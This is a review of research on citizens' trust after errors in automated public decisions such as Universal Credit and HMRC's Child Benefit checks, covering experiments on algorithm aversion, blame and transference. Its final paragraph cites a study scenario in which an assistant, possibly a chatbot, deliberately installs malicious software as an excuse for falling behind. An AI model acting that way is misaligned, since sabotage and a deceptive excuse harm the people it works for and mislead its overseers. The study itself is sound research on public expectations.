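# How citizens' trust recovers after errors in automated public decisions, and what caseworkers and other intermediaries contribute

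## What does it mean to trust an automated public decision?

Public agencies use software to calculate benefits, assess taxes, raise debts and select claims for fraud checks. An automated decision system is any software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, whether it follows fixed rules or uses a statistical model trained on past cases. Its mistakes can affect one household or thousands of people at once. Researchers in public administration, psychology and law study how these mistakes affect people's trust in the software, the agency and the state, and what, if anything, restores it. They also study the officials, reviewers, advisers and ombudsmen who can explain a wrong decision and sometimes correct it.

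Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, tops up low wages, so the amount changes every month with earnings. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), through a payroll feed called Real Time Information, and software at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the feed to adjust each payment. Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024), in *Universal Credit*, interviewed 44 claimants in Scotland, including a woman they call Tess. Her employer failed to report her pay one month and reported double pay the next. Her benefit swung with the reports, and at one point she received £100 and had to apply for an emergency grant. She contacted her company, the DWP and HMRC but could not get the payment recalculated. It was the third time an employer's reporting mistake had cost her money.

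Tess is the decision subject, the citizen the system makes a decision about. Caseworkers are the public employees who handle individual cases and deal with the people concerned. They have some discretion, or authority to depart from a rule or a system's output in an individual case. Under the Universal Credit regulations, for example, the DWP may set the payroll figure aside when it appears incorrect and use other evidence, such as payslips. CPAG's *Judicial Review Pre-Action Protocol Letter Before Claim* (2026) relies on this power. It is a template that the Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, publishes for advisers whose clients keep losing money to the same payroll error. Officials do not always use the power. Another of the Scottish claimants said that the DWP would not consider her payslips and told her to wait for HMRC's data.

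Several more terms apply to Tess's case. Human oversight is an official's formal role in monitoring, approving or overriding a system's output. Human review happens after a decision, when a person re-examines it, usually because the citizen contests it. Redress means putting things right for the person affected, by correction, repayment, compensation or apology. Administrative burden includes the hours on the phone, the paperwork and the worry. Tess's problem does not seem to be isolated. MoneySavingExpert, a consumer advice site, put the share of working claimants with a payroll-related error at about one in 18 in 2022, though that figure is rough.

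### How much the software decides

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the agency must tell the person about it, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These provisions came fully into force in February 2026. An official's nominal approval does not exempt an agency from them. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator's updated guidance calls for an official with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can override it.

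The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a "decision" to involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, beyond applying a rule that a human has already set. On that reading, the calculation that cut Tess's income may not have been an automated decision in law. This narrow reading would be a poor guide for research on trust, because most decision systems in public services are rule-based. Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

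In other cases a caseworker makes the decision with advice from software. Since 2018, Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for the Australian state of New South Wales, has used a model that compares debtors with people already known to be vulnerable, on more than 20 attributes such as age, address and amount owed. *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a caseworker then contacts the debtor, judges whether they really are vulnerable, and decides whether to offer something other than payment.

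A risk flag is meant only to open an investigation, but it can work as a decision if payments stop before staff have checked the case. In 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries into families who were receiving Child Benefit but who, according to Home Office travel records, seemed to have left the country. HMRC suspended the payments as it opened each enquiry and asked for proof of residence afterwards. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026), a report by the public spending watchdog, states that HMRC confirmed 38% of cases as ineligible; in 59% the family proved eligible or HMRC dropped the enquiry after checking payroll records. By late July 2026, according to HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), staff had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 of the families eligible.

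### Where the error comes from

In Tess's case, the calculation worked as its designers intended but used a false figure. Accurate data can also mislead. For example, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and over the land border appeared in the travel records as having left and never returned.

A wrongly coded rule produces errors even from correct data. Mears (2024), in *You reap what you code*, a summary of CPAG research on Universal Credit, gives the example of people already on Universal Credit who start to receive carer's allowance, a separate benefit. The software automatically deducts the allowance from their award but does not automatically add the extra amount for carers, so claimants who don't report being a carer miss out on it, although the department already holds the information. Everyone in that position gets the same wrong result, and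 correcting one person's award does not correct the others.

The fault is harder to identify when a model makes a wrong prediction. Since about 2022 the DWP has used a machine-learning model to score claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, and staff review claims that score above a threshold. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the model as trained on past fraudulent claims. An honest claim can resemble those closely enough to score above the threshold. There may then be no false record to correct or faulty rule to rewrite, since any threshold will catch some honest people.

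Finally, the design of an automated system can itself be unlawful. Before Revenue NSW built its vulnerability model, it had automated orders to take overdue debts straight from people's bank accounts, and the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. The state's Ombudsman concluded that full automation was unlawful because it removed the discretion that the law gave officials over each order. An order could therefore be unlawful even if the debtor owed the full amount. Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a federal agency automatically issued debt notices without a lawful basis, is another example.

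These sources of error can overlap. In its pilot, HMRC ran a payroll check before contacting anyone. It removed that check from the start of the process when it had to use temporary staff who lacked the experience to do it. The incorrect flags therefore came partly from the travel data and partly from a management choice.

The source of an error also matters for trust. A trust violation is an event that lowers trust, and researchers distinguish competence violations (failures of skill) from integrity violations (breaches of principle). A misreported wage looks like a competence violation, while a debt scheme without legal authority looks like an integrity violation. The missing carers' money could be either, depending on how long the department knew about it and why it didn't change the software.

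### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of the literature starts from a model of trust in organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to act in a certain way. Trustworthiness makes this willingness reasonable, and it has three parts. Ability is the skill to do the job, benevolence is concern for the interests of the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts.

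Smith and colleagues apply the model to government. Ability means delivering services and, for software, producing accurate and reliable output. Benevolence means caring for citizens' well-being, which includes fair procedure and giving people a voice. Integrity covers honesty, transparency and accountability. The model separates problems that Tess might otherwise feel as one grievance. The false report was a failure of ability on her employer's part. Whether anyone at the DWP cared that she had £100 to live on is a question about benevolence. If officials have a legal power to look at payslips and refuse to, their integrity is also in question.

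*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness, because people infer trustworthiness from limited cues and can overestimate or underestimate it. Trust repair is anything done after a violation to raise trust again, so an agency could in principle raise trust with a good apology while the faulty rule stays in the code. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political theorist Russell Hardin, who held that distrust is a proper attitude towards a government that performs badly. If he is right, low trust after an error may be an accurate judgement of the agency, and the question for recovery is whether trust rises when the agency has earned it.

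Reliance means acting on a system's output, and is distinct from both perceived trustworthiness and trust. In the model, perceived trustworthiness leads to trust and trust leads to trusting behaviour, but Everett and colleagues collect evidence that trust and behaviour are only loosely linked. Some people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural experiment, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but shifted their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

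Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on software, not trust it, because genuine trust presupposes goodwill or a response to commitments, and software is capable of neither. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI as something they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". The objection matters less for public decisions, because there is always an agency behind the software, and an agency can have intentions and break promises.

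### Whom the citizen trusts

A citizen affected by an automated public decision may trust the system, the official who answers her, the agency that runs the system, or the state as a whole, meaning the laws, courts and politicians behind the agency. She may trust one of these and not another. A claimant whom Bennett and colleagues call Pete thought the monthly calculation "a great idea" compared with the tax credits it replaced, which depended on people's own estimates. An adviser in Mears's research complained about the officials, whose messages to claimants amounted to "We are right, you're wrong". A survey that asks whether people trust "the decision" may measure trust in the system, the official, the agency or the state.

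Parviainen and colleagues also consider how far policymakers trust citizens, which surveys of citizens leave out. They suggest that governments may trust automation too much and claimants too little. HMRC's original practice of suspending payments before asking families about their eligibility fits that description. It later reversed the order, giving families a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any payment.

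### Why a citizen is not a user

Much of the psychology of trust in algorithms concerns people who use advice, such as a forecaster who sees a model's estimate and may follow or ignore it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err more readily than one would abandon a person who made the same error. If the forecaster shows it, it is visible at once, because she switches to another source. Tess could not switch, because Universal Credit has no alternative provider. The state can also tax and penalise people who would rather have nothing to do with it.

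A citizen's continued use of a system is weak evidence of trust. People who have lost trust may not apply for things they are entitled to, may not comply with requests, may complain, or may withdraw from a service where they can. Others keep using the system but check it closely. One woman in Mears's research had to contact the DWP every month for five months because the software kept counting a benefit she no longer received, and she began checking her statement each month before the money came. Judged by her claims alone, she relied on the system throughout. Dependence can also increase trust. Parviainen and colleagues cite work suggesting that people who feel powerless before a procedure they can't understand may compensate with groundless trust in the authorities.

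Complaints are also an ambiguous sign of trust. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints and compensation over the travel-data enquiries had stayed low. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people and handled more than 22,500 calls. Few complaints might mean most families were satisfied with the correction, or that they had their money back but no energy left to complain.

The citizen's next step often depends on a human intermediary, meaning anyone who explains, questions or corrects the system's decisions. Inside the agency these are caseworkers, call handlers and reviewers. Outside it they include welfare rights advisers, ombudsmen, tribunal judges, and sometimes journalists or other claimants in a Facebook group. HMRC announced its month's grace after widespread press reports of wrongly suspended payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped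 of Child Benefit*.

### What each kind of study can show

One of the three kinds of study that supply most of the evidence on recovery is the vignette experiment, in which participants read a short invented story, say about an algorithm that wrongly rejects a benefit claim, and rate their trust. The researchers vary one detail at random, such as whether the agency apologises, and compare the ratings. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference in ratings to the apology alone. But the participants have not lost money or waited on hold. They are judging a story, usually within minutes of reading it, so a higher rating after a fictional apology may not carry over to someone whose rent went unpaid.

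Laboratory advice tasks measure behaviour. Participants make a series of estimates, see an algorithm's suggestion each time, and choose how far to move towards it. A researcher can introduce an error and count the rounds until people rely on the suggestions again, which is the closest this literature comes to a recovery curve. Unlike citizens subject to an automated decision, participants can ignore the advice, and a bad suggestion costs them a small bonus at most. The results therefore probably apply better to caseworkers, who do receive recommendations, than to the people whose cases they handle. Because stated trust and reliance diverge, a vignette study and an advice task can also produce opposite results that are both valid.

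Interview studies reach people who were actually affected. Bennett and colleagues followed 25 of their claimants for six to twelve months, with an update roughly every two weeks and an interview at the end. They could therefore see the order of events and how long a correction took (about two months for a disputed payroll figure). But they recruited through food banks, community centres and other charities, which tends to over-represent people in difficulty, and they set out to study burdens and did not measure anyone's trust before the error. Mears drew on 28 claimants, 13 advisers and a bank of problem cases sent in by advisers and members of the public, so that material is skewed in the same way. Work like this can show how trust might be lost or regained and whom people blame, but not how often this happens.

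Official reports and agency case studies need similar care. The National Audit Office concluded that the travel-data enquiries had harmed public trust, citing media coverage and scrutiny in Parliament rather than a survey. Smith and colleagues present Revenue NSW's use of AI as widely accepted. They interviewed developers, managers, regulators and people who represent affected citizens, so they mostly document acceptance among officials and watchdogs, and debtors may see it differently.

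## Do citizens punish an automated error more than an official's error?

Citizens can react to a wrong decision by trusting the system or the agency less and by blaming somebody. In experiments, people tend to rate software as less fair and less accurate than a person who makes the same mistake. But they don't consistently blame the agency more when software makes the mistake, and in a Chinese experiment they blamed the authorities less. All of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks or invented scenarios.

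### The original algorithm aversion experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Statistical models usually predict better than people do, yet forecasters often prefer a person's forecast. The researchers suspected that this was because forecasters see the models make mistakes. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow detour will probably dismiss the mistake, but if her satnav picked it, she may hesitate to use the satnav again.

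In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They saw details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers told them that a statistical model could make the same predictions from the same information. Some participants then made 15 practice predictions and learned how far off they were, some saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Finally, everyone chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

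Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own predictions, but those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This happened in every study that varied what people saw, including two with a different task (ranking US states by airline passengers) in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when the alternative was another person's predictions. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person's mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on that person.

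The confidence ratings help to explain this. In the first study, the control group rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale and in themselves at 2.70. People who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49. People who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, and the difference from the control group was small enough to be chance. So people started out more confident in the model than in themselves, and lost that extra confidence when they saw it perform. In the largest study, with 1,036 online participants, confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34, still well above the 2.83 that the same people gave themselves. Participants who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

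These experiments differ from a benefits decision because participants saw a series of imperfect predictions, which in the admissions task missed by about 23 percentiles on average, rather than one mistake that harmed someone. Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. They are cautious about this because it compares separate studies, but aversion may be stronger in people whose own judgement the software would replace, which describes caseworkers better than claimants.

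Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people modify the output suits caseworkers better than citizens. A caseworker with discretion can adjust a recommendation, but the person whose money depends on it can usually only contest the decision afterwards.

### The same mistake by a model and by an analyst

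The forecasting studies did not compare equal mistakes, because the model made smaller errors than the people did. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) made that comparison in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed 179 American online workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely the person was to repay. They attributed the predictions to a "credit analyst" in half the design and to a "statistical model" in the other half, and kept everything else about them the same. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the prediction.

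Four of the ten predictions were wrong, and each wrongly labeled someone who had repaid the loan as a bad risk. In one version the errors affected two men and two women, and in the other all four affected women.

Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the analyst. The gap appeared after a single wrong prediction and widened when the errors all fell on women. Participants rated an analyst who was biased against women about the same as a model that spread its errors evenly. That is a heavy penalty for the model, but the sample was small and the participants were judging a bank's decisions about strangers. The same sort of error occurs in public services, for example when the DWP's model scores an honest claim for an advance as suspicious.

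People may trust software less than officials even before an error, so a lower rating afterwards does not by itself prove that the error did more damage. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment, none of which involved an error. Respondents trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in every area except investment. Some of the gap measured after a mistake therefore probably existed before it. In Mok and colleagues' experiment, however, the difference appeared as soon as people saw a mistake, which is some evidence that the mistake adds to the gap.

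People's initial trust in an automated system seems to vary with the task. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were predicting numbers, and they began by trusting the model more than themselves. Mok and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe a similar pattern: people accept algorithms more readily for tasks that look objective than for tasks that seem to need a human touch. If that carries over to government, people may start with a good deal of trust in a tax calculation, and a visible mistake could reduce it a lot. A mistake may reduce trust less in a system that scores the risk of child abuse, because people already doubted it.

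In a RAND study, *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked a sample of the US public to judge decisions about employment and unemployment that were identical except that either an algorithm or a human made them. Respondents were more likely to see the algorithmic process as unfair, prone to error and opaque, but not consistently more likely to see it as biased. The researchers call this overall pattern an algorithmic penalty. On fairness, accuracy and transparency, the penalty was larger among white non-Hispanic respondents than among Hispanic and non-white respondents.

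The RAND result on bias is slightly at odds with that of Mok and colleagues, whose participants punished a biased model more than a biased analyst, but the two experiments measured different things. Mok and colleagues showed people a bias in the outcomes and asked how fair the predictions were. The RAND respondents could think an algorithm unfair without suspecting it of prejudice, for example because nobody would listen to their side. The RAND team also found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical about the future of such decisions, which is a reason to doubt that public wariness will fade with familiarity.

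### Which failures cost an agency trust

In June 2019, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021), in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, gave 1,460 American adults recruited online one of eight short descriptions of a local agency that used a predictive algorithm. Half of the descriptions were about a health department that used it to estimate a child's risk of abuse or neglect. The other half were about a court that used it to estimate whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial. Both were modelled on real American systems. Each description mentioned one failing (bias, a lack of transparency, or a lack of human responsiveness) or none.

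Respondents rated their feelings about the system, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of service, each from −10 to 10. The table shows how much the average ratings differed from those of people who read about the same systems without a failing.

| Failing in the description | Feelings | Trust | Quality of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
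| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias had the largest effect, lowering scores for feelings and quality by about a third of a standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, so this is a modest but real shift. The effects of a lack of transparency ranged from 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations. For a lack of human responsiveness, only the fall in feelings was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the fall in trust could easily be chance.

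Schiff and colleagues expected people to be more upset on behalf of children than defendants, but found no statistically significant differences between the two settings. Conservatives generally viewed the algorithms more favourably than liberals did, but both groups reacted similarly to the failings.

Few respondents changed their ratings much when they read that a system lacked human responsiveness. Human contact may matter far more to people once they need it, but this experiment couldn't detect that. It also had no version in which an official was biased or secretive, so it ranks the failings of automated systems against each other but can't show whether the public would have punished an official less for the same conduct.

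Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did include a human comparison, in a British experiment with 1,198 participants in its final analysis. Each person read three descriptions, one each on tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. In some versions officials did the work. In others AI did it, and the text stressed benefits such as efficiency. Three further versions kept the benefits and each added one warning, either that the state would become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise, that people might not be able to challenge the decisions fully, or that nobody could easily see how the system reached them.

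When the description mentioned only benefits, trust in government averaged 3.71, up from 3.21 in the human version, but people also felt they had less control over government decisions. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below the level in the human version. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 on a seven-point scale to 5.43 with the warnings about dependency and opacity, and to 5.36 with the warning about challenges. Between 66% and 71% of people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

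None of these descriptions involved a particular mistake, so the experiment is about the conditions under which people expect to suffer one. British respondents did not object to automation as such, and on average they trusted the government more when automation seemed to work. Their trust fell when they learned that they might have no way to question it. In a pre-test with 301 people, this warning also made respondents less likely to agree that they could effectively contest unfair treatment by the state. After an error, a claimant who finds that the office won't look at her payslips learns the same thing from experience.

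The experiment measured trust in the national government, not in the tax office or the benefits agency. It shows that a description of one system can shift that trust, at least briefly. How far a real failure affects trust in other systems, an effect known as algorithmic transference, and in the state is a separate question.

### Whom people blame

After an automated error, a citizen may lose trust in the software and still hold the agency entirely responsible for using it, or may blame the computer and not the officials. Critics of automation in government worry about the second response because it would let agencies pass off their mistakes as technical problems.

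People in the Netherlands seem to hold a public organisation to the same standard whether an algorithm or an official discriminates. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people. They found no sign that respondents were more lenient towards the organisation when an algorithm discriminated, although people might have seen this discrimination as unintended because an algorithm has no prejudice of its own.

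Chinese respondents reacted differently. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 citizens to judge hypothetical administrative errors by government authorities. Respondents assigned less blame when the error came from AI or from a decision officials had made with AI assistance. If people react this way outside a survey, an agency that automates will face less public anger over its mistakes, and the people it wrongs will depend more on formal routes such as appeals and audits.

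Tao and colleagues found that blame also rose when the scenario described how deserving the victim was. That differs from the American result on trust, which did not clearly depend on whether an algorithm judged children at risk or criminal defendants. The studies differ too much for a firm conclusion, but it would make sense for sympathy to affect blame more than trust. A newspaper story about a sick claimant gives readers a reason to be angry with whoever stopped her money, but may tell them little new about how reliable the system is.

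In the Dutch and Chinese experiments people judged organisations, but Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about an individual official. In their scenario a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge decides alone, follows a recommendation of probation or overrides a recommendation of prison. The recommendation comes from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much blame each party deserved.

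In the first study, which combined two samples with 2,765 people in total, people blamed the judge slightly more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, by 9% of the length of the scale, and about 6% more for disagreeing with it. Legal scholars had predicted that following the algorithm would protect the judge from blame and that ignoring it would expose him to more, but neither prediction held up. Whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer made no significant difference. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. In a second study with 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and Ozer and colleagues advise against reading much into them. The finding that the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame holds up fairly well.

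The researchers also looked for reasons. Many respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm thought he should have relied more on his own judgement, and those respondents blamed him more. The researchers admit that the statistical method behind this finding is fragile. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents who trusted experts most gave him about a third more blame than those who trusted experts least.

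Officials may not know this. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from the algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges expect the recommendation to take some of the blame if things go wrong. If the survey results are right, the public will not shift the blame as those judges expect. The same would apply to a caseworker who approves a software recommendation because it feels safer than departing from it, since human oversight makes her answerable for the result either way.

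### Why the findings on blame conflict

The type of wrong is one possible explanation. The Dutch respondents judged discrimination, which most people would see as a breach of principle, while the Chinese respondents judged administrative errors, which look more like failures of skill. People might excuse a computer's mistake but not discrimination, whether by a computer or an official. An agency would then take full blame for a risk score that singles out immigrants, but might take less for a miscalculated payment. The American experiment counts against this, though not decisively, because the judge's mistake involved no discrimination and the algorithm still didn't make people more lenient towards him.

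That scenario was also unusual because the mistake favoured the person the decision was about, and a stranger died. Automated errors in welfare and tax mostly harm the person the decision is about, because the agency withholds money she is entitled to or demands money she doesn't owe. Ozer and colleagues point to evidence that the public judges the two kinds of mistake differently. They could not test a wrongful imprisonment, because nobody can know whether the prisoner would have offended if the judge had released him.

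Nationality may also explain the difference, since the two Western samples did not punish automated errors less than officials' errors and the Chinese sample did. Dutch respondents may have been especially alert to the subject after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Chinese respondents may think better of government technology, or may be less willing to blame the authorities in a survey. These explanations are guesses. With a single experiment from each of the two countries, nobody can separate the effect of the country from the effects of the scenario and the questions. A finding about accountability from one political system may not hold in another.

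The studies also measured different outcomes. Alon-Barkat and colleagues asked about responsibility, and Tao and colleagues asked about blame. These overlap, but a person might hold an agency responsible for repaying her while accepting that no one there behaved badly. If people make that distinction, both results could be right. The authorities would owe the same redress after an automated error as after an official's error, but the public would condemn them less.

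*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) also supports the idea that blame depends on whom people are asked to judge. When people considered the harm from an algorithm serious or the treatment unfair, they blamed the system's designers and users more, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI. Their blame for the AI depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Whether the system could explain itself did not affect how much they blamed the system, its designers or its users. So a survey that asks people how much they blame the software may be a poor measure of how angry they are with the agency. In the American experiment, blaming the algorithm did not reduce blame for the judge.

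Differences in the outcome measured don't fully explain the conflicting results. Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, as Tao and colleagues did, but found that using AI did not reduce it. The results conflict most directly when an official decided with software advice, which lowered blame in the Chinese scenarios but not in the American ones. The remaining differences are the country, the kind of mistake, and whether respondents were judging an authority or one named office-holder who made the final decision. People may find it easier to hold an individual judge responsible for his own judgement than a government department.

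People's willingness to act is perhaps a better guide to accountability than either rating. The RAND team asked respondents whether they would use legal processes against a problematic decision. The team found little evidence that an algorithm's involvement would discourage them. If anything, respondents were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human's. These answers concerned an imagined case and don't show how many people would actually bring a claim, which takes time and money.

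### Systems that the agency bought

Alon-Barkat and colleagues also varied who developed the algorithm. Dutch respondents held the public organisation more responsible for discrimination when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside party had. Of the four explanations for the conflicting findings on blame, only this one has been tested directly in a single experiment. Chinese respondents may have been more lenient partly because they pictured a system from a technology company, but nobody has checked.

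The American experiment again gives a reason for doubt. Respondents blamed the judge even though "computer scientists and criminal justice experts" had built the algorithm. Perhaps who built an algorithm matters more when people assess an organisation, which might have built its own system, than when they assess a judge, whom nobody expects to write software.

The Dutch finding matters in practice because private firms supply so much government software. Ozer and colleagues report that at least four US states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that assesses the risk of defendants, in bail hearings or sentencing, and that at least 20 police agencies have used PredPol, another commercial program, to decide where to send patrols. Intellectual property rules often prevent the public from learning what data such systems use or how they reach their predictions. An agency that buys software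 may therefore be harder to question and, if the Dutch result holds elsewhere, citizens may also hold it less responsible when the software discriminates. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could leave gaps in accountability.

Buying a system doesn't entirely shield an agency. According to Ozer and colleagues, a number of American jurisdictions have dropped their contracts for such tools, or decided against new ones, as public scrutiny has grown. But this came only after years of controversy over accuracy and racial bias. Someone who receives a wrong decision has usually never dealt with the supplier and can't appeal to it. The supplier may be able to fix the code, but in most cases only the agency can recalculate what she is owed and pay it. If the public holds the supplier partly responsible, the agency is under less pressure to correct the decision.

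## Does one system's failure damage trust in other systems and in the government?

Many people learned from the press that HMRC had wrongly suspended Child Benefit based on travel records. Some of them may now be warier of other government software, such as the DWP's model for scoring claims for advances, even though a different department runs it for a different purpose. This tendency to assume, after one algorithm fails, that others will too is called algorithmic transference. In experiments, people generalise from a failed algorithm more than from a failed official. The evidence that this lowers trust in government is weaker, and personal experience of an algorithm seems to affect wider trust less than one might expect.

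### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, named the effect and tested it in 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total, registering their methods in advance. In the first study, participants read a news article about a real case from Arkansas, in which state-funded home care for Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job for Kentucky was to miscalculate, and the second group rated how likely a person was to do so.

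Other studies used different stories and participants. In one, Americans read an article about Universal Credit, the benefit that went wrong for Tess, and answered questions about Social Security calculations in Arkansas. In another, people who worked or had trained in technology learned about a Michigan couple whom the state had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud, and answered questions about fraud checks in their own state. The table gives the average ratings in seven of the studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make mistakes) to 7 (likely to).

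| Decision and participants | Another algorithm | Another person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care hours (205 online workers) | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social Security (300, national sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Unemployment fraud (202 technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefit (502 online workers) | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Disability benefit (299, national sample) | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
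| Cash aid for families (201 parents or expectant parents) | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints (200 online workers) | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The gap ranges from about half a point to a full point and is always in the same direction. It was about as large among the technology workers as in the national samples.

Every participant read about a failure, and nobody rated the Kentucky algorithm without first hearing about the Arkansas one, so the studies can't show how much the article lowered anyone's opinion. Some of the gap may come from doubts about algorithms that people already had. In several studies, the researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate. But that figure covers calculations in general, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms did worse.

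The human version of the story is also a bit odd, because participants read that Michigan "employed a person" to calculate unemployment benefits and that most of the calculations were wrong. They may have pictured one incompetent employee and seen little reason to expect the same of staff in another state. An algorithm that handles every claim is more like a whole office or procedure. Longoni and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in a study with 299 people, in which an algorithm, a person or a company miscalculated the benefits. Participants generalised more from the algorithm (an average rating of 5.14 for another algorithm) than from the person (4.46) or the company (4.21), which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

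### Why algorithms seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap through social categories. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own. In a preliminary survey, 300 people rated how far various algorithms and people belonged to the same group as themselves. Algorithms scored 1.86 out of 7 and people 5.34. If people see algorithms as much alike, they have reason to treat the failure of one as evidence about the rest.

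The researchers tested this explanation in the study of 502 people in the table by also asking participants how similar they thought the algorithms (or people) doing this kind of work across the country were. Algorithms scored 5.60 and people 4.46. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap. The remaining 0.19 could be due to chance. The researchers also tested two rival explanations, but neither scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI nor beliefs about whether the failure had internal or external causes made a difference to the gap.

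However, participants rated similarity after they had judged the second algorithm, so someone who had just said that the Arkansas algorithm would probably fail like the Michigan one may have called the two similar to be consistent. The second test is better because the researchers varied perceived similarity themselves. They told about half of another 403 participants that states use different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. Without this note, the ratings were 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could easily be chance.

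If people simply disliked algorithms, the note should have made little difference, so its effect is decent evidence for the similarity account. But the note told participants almost outright that one algorithm was no guide to another, and survey participants may accept this more readily than newspaper readers would. The statement would also have to be true for an agency to use it. Longoni and colleagues think generalising may be unwarranted, because agencies use different contractors or build their own systems. But a defendant in one of the states that have used the COMPAS program would have good reason to worry about its failure in another state.

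The closest test by other researchers gives mixed support. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked Americans to read about an assistant at work who either deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind or did something harmless. In their first study, with 720 people, participants then judged either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general. On a seven-point scale, expectations of bad behaviour from chatbots were 2.74 among people who read about harmless conduct and 3.93 among those who read about the malicious software. For human assistants, the figures were 2.67 and 3.49. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

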